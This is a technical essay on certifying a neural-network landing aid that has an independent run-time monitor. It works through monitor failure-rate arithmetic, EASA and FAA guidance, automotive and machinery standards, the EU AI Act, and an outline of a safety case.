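Suppose the monitor's hardware fails silently at a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour and technicians test it every 100 hours. A breakdown is equally likely at any point between tests, so it stays hidden for 50 hours on average. The monitor is therefore out of service for 10⁻⁵ × 50, or 0.05%, of the time. If its breakdowns are independent of the function's failures, they add 10⁻⁴ × 0.0005, or 5 × 10⁻⁸, undetected failures an hour, which raises the original bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ by about 45%.

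Testing the monitor more often reduces this extra rate in proportion. A self-test before each two-hour flight would cut it to 10⁻⁹ an hour. Testing every 10,000 hours would raise it to about 5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, and the monitor's hidden breakdowns would then matter far more than any flaw in its program.

These figures are correct only if the test finds every breakdown. PTC's *Figure D15*, a software vendor's help page, reproduces an example from the aviation safety guide ARP4761 in which the test verifies only 95% of the monitor's operation. If the same were true of the landing aid's monitor, every test would miss 5% of its breakdowns, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. Over an aircraft's life of 100,000 hours, such a breakdown would stay hidden for 50,000 hours on average, so the monitor would not be working about 2.5% of the time. There would be roughly 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ undetected failures an hour, more than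 20 times the original bound. More frequent testing wouldn't reduce this rate.

The untested 5% is often at the end of the chain. A self-test may confirm that the monitor's program recognises a false position without checking that the relay can still open. A better test, run on the ground, feeds in a false position and confirms that the aid disconnects. The E-Gas guidelines similarly have carmakers test the shut-off paths in every driving cycle.

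## Getting a monitored learned component accepted

An applicant who has measured how much protection a monitor gives still has to persuade a regulator to accept the whole system. The landing aid's applicant will hope that a good monitor reduces the evidence needed for the neural network. As of late 2026, aviation regulators in Europe and the United States allow this only to a limited extent, and much of their guidance is still in draft.

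The usual evidence for software is little help with a neural network. At level C, DO-178C requires tests that execute every statement in a program. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. A single test image could therefore give 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing about the network.

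### What EASA asks of a monitor

In March 2024 EASA published Issue 02 of a concept paper that sets objectives for learned components. The objectives cover AI that assists a person (Level 1) and AI that works with a person as a team (Level 2). The paper is guidance, not law, but EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design.

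Several objectives concern monitoring, and the last column of the table shows how the landing aid might meet each one. ODD stands for operational design domain.

| Objective | What the system must be able to do | In the landing aid |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Indicate how much confidence its output deserves | A range around each position |
| EXP-05 | "monitor that its inputs are within the specified ODD boundaries" | The cone rules and the four image measures |
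| EXP-06 | "monitor that its outputs are within the specified operational AI/ML constituent performance boundaries" | The comparison with the satellite position |
| EXP-07 | Check that confidence stays "within the specified operational level" | Rejection of any position whose range is too wide |
| EXP-08 | Record what these monitors report | A log for engineers and investigators |

EXP-05 covers the distribution of the inputs as well as their range, so the cone rules alone would not satisfy it. Checks on the input distribution were poor at picking out the network's errors in the runway experiment, but they can show when the aircraft has left conditions like those in the test. The network's test results apply only within those conditions.

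EASA suggests a method for EXP-07 but not for EXP-06, which is harder to meet. The satellite fix provides a way to meet EXP-06 while the signal lasts.

### What credit the monitor earns

EASA gives credit for a monitor as "safety risk mitigation". Applicants who can't meet every objective on training the network and explaining its behaviour can cover the remaining risk with a monitor that shuts off bad output and a conventional backup that takes over. This credit doesn't extend to other gaps, such as an incomplete safety assessment or weak information security. The more critical the function, the more likely EASA is to want a monitor in addition to the other evidence.

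A monitor might also lower the network's assurance level. However, EASA will at first accept no level A or B items inside a learned constituent, which is the network together with the programs that prepare its input and process its output. EASA also forbids reducing the level of any item within the constituent.

These limits matter for the landing aid because EASA's paper includes a similar aid, from Daedalean, and EASA judges that this aid could contribute to failures as severe as hazardous. A hazardous failure normally calls for level B, which EASA won't yet accept in a learned constituent. But if a conventional monitor is assigned level B and losing the aid is only a major failure, the ordinary allocation rules would put the learned constituent at level C.

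EASA names ARP4754B, which contains the principles behind those rules, as a basis for assigning levels down to the constituent, which supports this reading. Bezzecchi and colleagues emphasize the stricter reading, writing that a learned component gets no reduction in level merely for being part of a larger system. An independent monitor is a better reason for a reduction, so both readings may be right, but an applicant should get EASA's agreement before designing around the lower level.

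The monitor would have to be outside the learned constituent and use conventional software, because a learned monitor at level A or B would break the first limit. A box monitor might count as learned, because it takes its bounds from training data.

Daedalean's aid has six monitoring functions. They check the sensors, the image and the system's internal health, test components at power-up, control whether the output is enabled, and signal when the pilot should abandon the landing. EASA's illustrative layout puts five of them on the main processing unit, which also calculates the aircraft's position from the network's output. One fault there could corrupt the position and disable the monitors. That may be tolerable in an advisory aid, but an applicant who wants a lower level for the network would have to separate the monitors further from the position calculation.

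### Evidence for the network itself

EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the evidence about the network itself. The applicant has to show that the training data covers the design domain, that the network was tested on separate data, and that small changes in an image don't produce large changes in the network's output. Engineers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a smaller one in the aircraft, so the applicant must also show that the conversion didn't make the network perform worse.

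One objective, LM-04, asks for a limit on how much worse the network could do in service than in testing. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives such a limit with 95% confidence:

> true error rate ≤ error rate in the test + √(3 ÷ 2n)

Here n is the number of independent test cases. In the runway experiment, the network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 images, so the limit is 22.8%. But those images showed only 79 runways. If further images of the same runway add nothing new, n is 79 and the limit rises to 34%. Both limits hold only for images from the same source as the test set. They are also limits on the average error rate, so the rate in haze could be much higher.

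EASA wants the applicant to use such results to estimate cautiously how often each dangerous failure will occur, but acknowledges that this is still difficult. An error rate per image is a poor guide by itself to the rate of failures per flight hour, because neighbouring images share errors and later processing removes some errors.

The design domain must also match how pilots will use the aircraft. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on translating that use into a design domain. Suppose the manual allows landings in a 25-knot crosswind. At 60 metres per second, the aircraft has to point about 12 degrees into the wind to stay on the centreline. Dario and colleagues' cone allows only 10, so either the monitor would reject correct positions on windy days or the network would need training images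 from a wider range of angles.

### Rules still in draft

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. It published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025 and Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The notice contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, and a second notice will link them to existing aviation rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September EASA was moving toward requirements for each area of aviation.

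Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA's description of the first notice. The rules would limit how critical a learned system can be at first and forbid it to keep learning in service. Organisations would have to set measurable performance indicators and detect deviations from them. This monitoring looks for trends across a fleet and can't stop a wrong position during a landing. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use. That objection would apply to the landing aid's network however good its monitor was.

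Proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 (advanced automation). EASA (2026) explains that the person in charge of a Level 3 system may be somewhere else or absent. A monitor for such a system could not rely on a pilot as its fallback.

Industry committees at SAE International and EUROCAE are also writing a joint standard for learned components, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The two bodies were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but in late October the committee's web page (EUROCAE, *WG-114*) still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 for the standard and mid-2027 for the supporting examples. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

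### The American approach

The FAA works from individual projects instead of general rules. For each new kind of design, it records the agreed way of showing compliance in an Issue Paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe the agreement for a Collins function that recommends a cruising altitude. The function uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. It is at level D because it only advises the pilot.

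Collins described the network, its design domain, and its training data and process, and supplied test results. The network was one part of a larger program, but the FAA did not relax its assurance level for that reason. The network was an easy first case because the original algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any test input, whereas no algorithm can do that for the landing aid.

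The FAA also thinks the draft joint standard concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. It wants evidence about the network's precision, behaviour, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small input changes and coverage of the possible inputs. None of these is a property of a monitor, but the FAA's definition of behaviour includes what the network does outside its design domain, where a monitor could help by blocking the output.

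### Approvals so far

In 2025 Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals by the end of that year. EASA had already worked with Daedalean to study one possible product, a system that detects other aircraft visually. EASA's report on that work, *CoDANN II*, includes a section on run-time monitoring and unusual inputs.

The first approvals may have taken longer than expected. EASA's September 2026 conference paper reviews the agency's recent work on AI and mentions no approved product. An applicant therefore has little public precedent for how much credit a monitor will receive. The Collins agreement settled what evidence the FAA would accept, but it gave no credit for a monitor.

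### Cars and industrial machines

Carmakers can give a monitor more credit, since ISO 26262 lets a sufficiently independent monitor take on a whole ASIL D requirement. However, a self-driving car can seldom operate without its perception network, so the network still needs its own safety integrity level.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the car standards to learned components. Developers derive safety requirements for the component from the vehicle's hazards, show that the data suits those requirements, and argue that the remaining errors are tolerable. A monitor can support that argument, but it doesn't replace the work on data and testing.

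UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case but sets no pass mark. A developer can base much of the case on a monitor if an independent assessor finds the evidence convincing. The developer must also choose measurements, such as the number of obstacles the monitor missed, that would show during service if part of the argument was wrong. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the drafters of ED-324 drew on UL 4600.

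For machines in general, ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 classifies AI by its relation to the safety function. If a network runs a machine and a conventional monitor protects people from it, the network is outside the safety function, though it still affects how often the monitor has to act. If the network itself detects people and stops the machine, it is the safety function and needs much stronger evidence. TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements, so ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, to provide them. DIN's *Goals, Methods and Metrics for Automated/Semi-Automated Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems* (2025) covers performance loss that isn't caused by an attack.

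### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation makes a similar distinction. From 20 January 2027, an outside body will have to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". A learned person detector that stops a robot arm could fall into this category, but a learned controller for the same arm would not if a conventional light curtain did the stopping. It is debatable whether a network that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving.

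The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component more broadly, as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Adding a monitor therefore doesn't automatically take a learned component outside the Act. A safety component counts as high-risk if the product also needs an outside assessment under other EU law. Its maker then has to manage risks, control the quality of the data, keep records and provide for human oversight. Backups and fail-safe plans count under the Act as ways to make a system robust, but they don't remove the other duties.

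The Act applies to aircraft indirectly. Article 108 requires aviation rules to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, and EASA wrote the 2025 notice in response. Anyone seeking approval for the landing aid would therefore deal with EASA rather than a separate AI authority.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its original text applied the high-risk duties to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Member states' representatives confirmed a compromise on the amendments on 13 May 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

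### The dispute over credit

Supporters of run-time assurance think a trusted monitor and fallback should be enough to let an unassured component fly. ASTM F3269 follows this idea by applying the strict assurance level to the parts around the complex function. If those parts keep the aircraft safe whatever the network does, the quality of its training data is a commercial matter. Manufacturers could also retrain the network without repeating most of the approval. Learning assurance also offers fairly weak evidence. A limit of 23% or 34% on errors per image is far less reassuring than a complete analysis of a short monitoring program.

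The opposing view is that the component needs its own assurance because monitors miss failures and trip too often. Regulators are closer to this view. Britain's military regulator, for example, regards AI as conceptually the same as any other way of developing a system, and expects engineers to assure the result (MAA (2025)).

The arithmetic mostly supports the regulators when the stakes are high. Undetected failures occur at a rate of M + F × q, where F is the network's dangerous failure rate and q is the monitor's miss rate. If an unassured network fails dangerously once in 100 hours and the monitor has a very good miss rate of 10⁻⁴, F × q alone is 10⁻⁶ an hour, a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic condition. Even a perfect monitor would have to disconnect the aid once every 100 hours, but the limit for a major loss is about once in 100,000 hours.

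The supporters have a good case when failures are milder. Suppose a wrong output is a major failure and a missing output is a minor one. The function then needs an F of about 10⁻³, which some 3,000 hours of operation without a dangerous error would support with 95% confidence. The monitor needs a q of 10⁻², which requires testing it on 299 representative failures without a miss. A manufacturer could collect both sets of evidence in a test programme without examining the network's internal workings. The monitor would still need to be independent enough to keep shared failures, M, rare, and its false alarms would count towards the limit on losses.

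So the choice between the two positions depends largely on how bad it is to lose the function or to get a wrong answer from it. Giving every monitored component the same credit would be too lenient for a landing aid in fog and probably too strict for a program that suggests cruising altitudes.

### A safety case for the landing aid

The applicant's safety case has to connect the monitor, the network and the pilot in one argument. Its main parts might be:

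| Part | What the applicant claims | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The aid shows a position to the pilot in clear daylight, on approaches to a single marked runway, and switches off at least 430 metres before it. No autopilot uses the position. | Operating limits, pilot's manual |
| Hazards | A wrong position is the most severe failure, and losing the position is major. | Hazard assessment, simulator trials with pilots |
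| Position monitor | It disconnects the aid in time when the error exceeds the limit, and seldom does so otherwise. | Level A software evidence, fault injection, recorded flights |
| Satellite reference | The aid switches off if the monitor loses a sufficiently accurate fix. | Receiver tests, including jamming and false signals |
| Independence | No single fault defeats both the aid and the monitor. | The shared-item checklist, circuit diagrams, tests of the relay |
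| Network | It meets its level C requirements throughout the design domain. | Learning assurance, tests on new runways, checks on the converted network |
| Input monitors | They reject images from outside the design domain. | Tests at and beyond each limit |
| Fallback | The pilot can break off safely after a disconnection at any permitted distance. | Simulator and flight trials |
| Service | The manufacturer will notice if the aid gets worse, and will treat each retrained network as a design change. | Recorded monitor results, thresholds for investigation |

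Under the fourth row, the aid loses much of its value because the pilot can't use it when satellite signals fail. But without an independent reference, the applicant would have to rely on the much weaker image monitors.

The numerical limits also leave little margin. If the applicant gets F down to 10⁻⁵ an hour, correct shutdowns alone reach the limit for a major loss, leaving no room for false alarms. The best value that Littlewood and Rushby find credible for P, the probability that the monitor is imperfect, is 10⁻⁴. With that value, F × P is 10⁻⁹ an hour, which is the whole allowance for a catastrophic condition and leaves nothing for faults in shared parts.

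If the aid only advises a pilot who can see the runway, the applicant could argue that a wrong position is hazardous instead of catastrophic, as EASA does for Daedalean's aid. The limit is then 10⁻⁷. Even with a less optimistic P of 10⁻³, F × P is 10⁻⁸, which leaves 9 × 10⁻⁸ for shared faults. This lower rating assumes that pilots notice when the display disagrees with the view outside. Boeing's similar assumption about pilots and MCAS proved wrong. The applicant should test the assumption in a simulator with pilots who don't expect a fault, using a slow sideways drift that stays just under the monitor's threshold.
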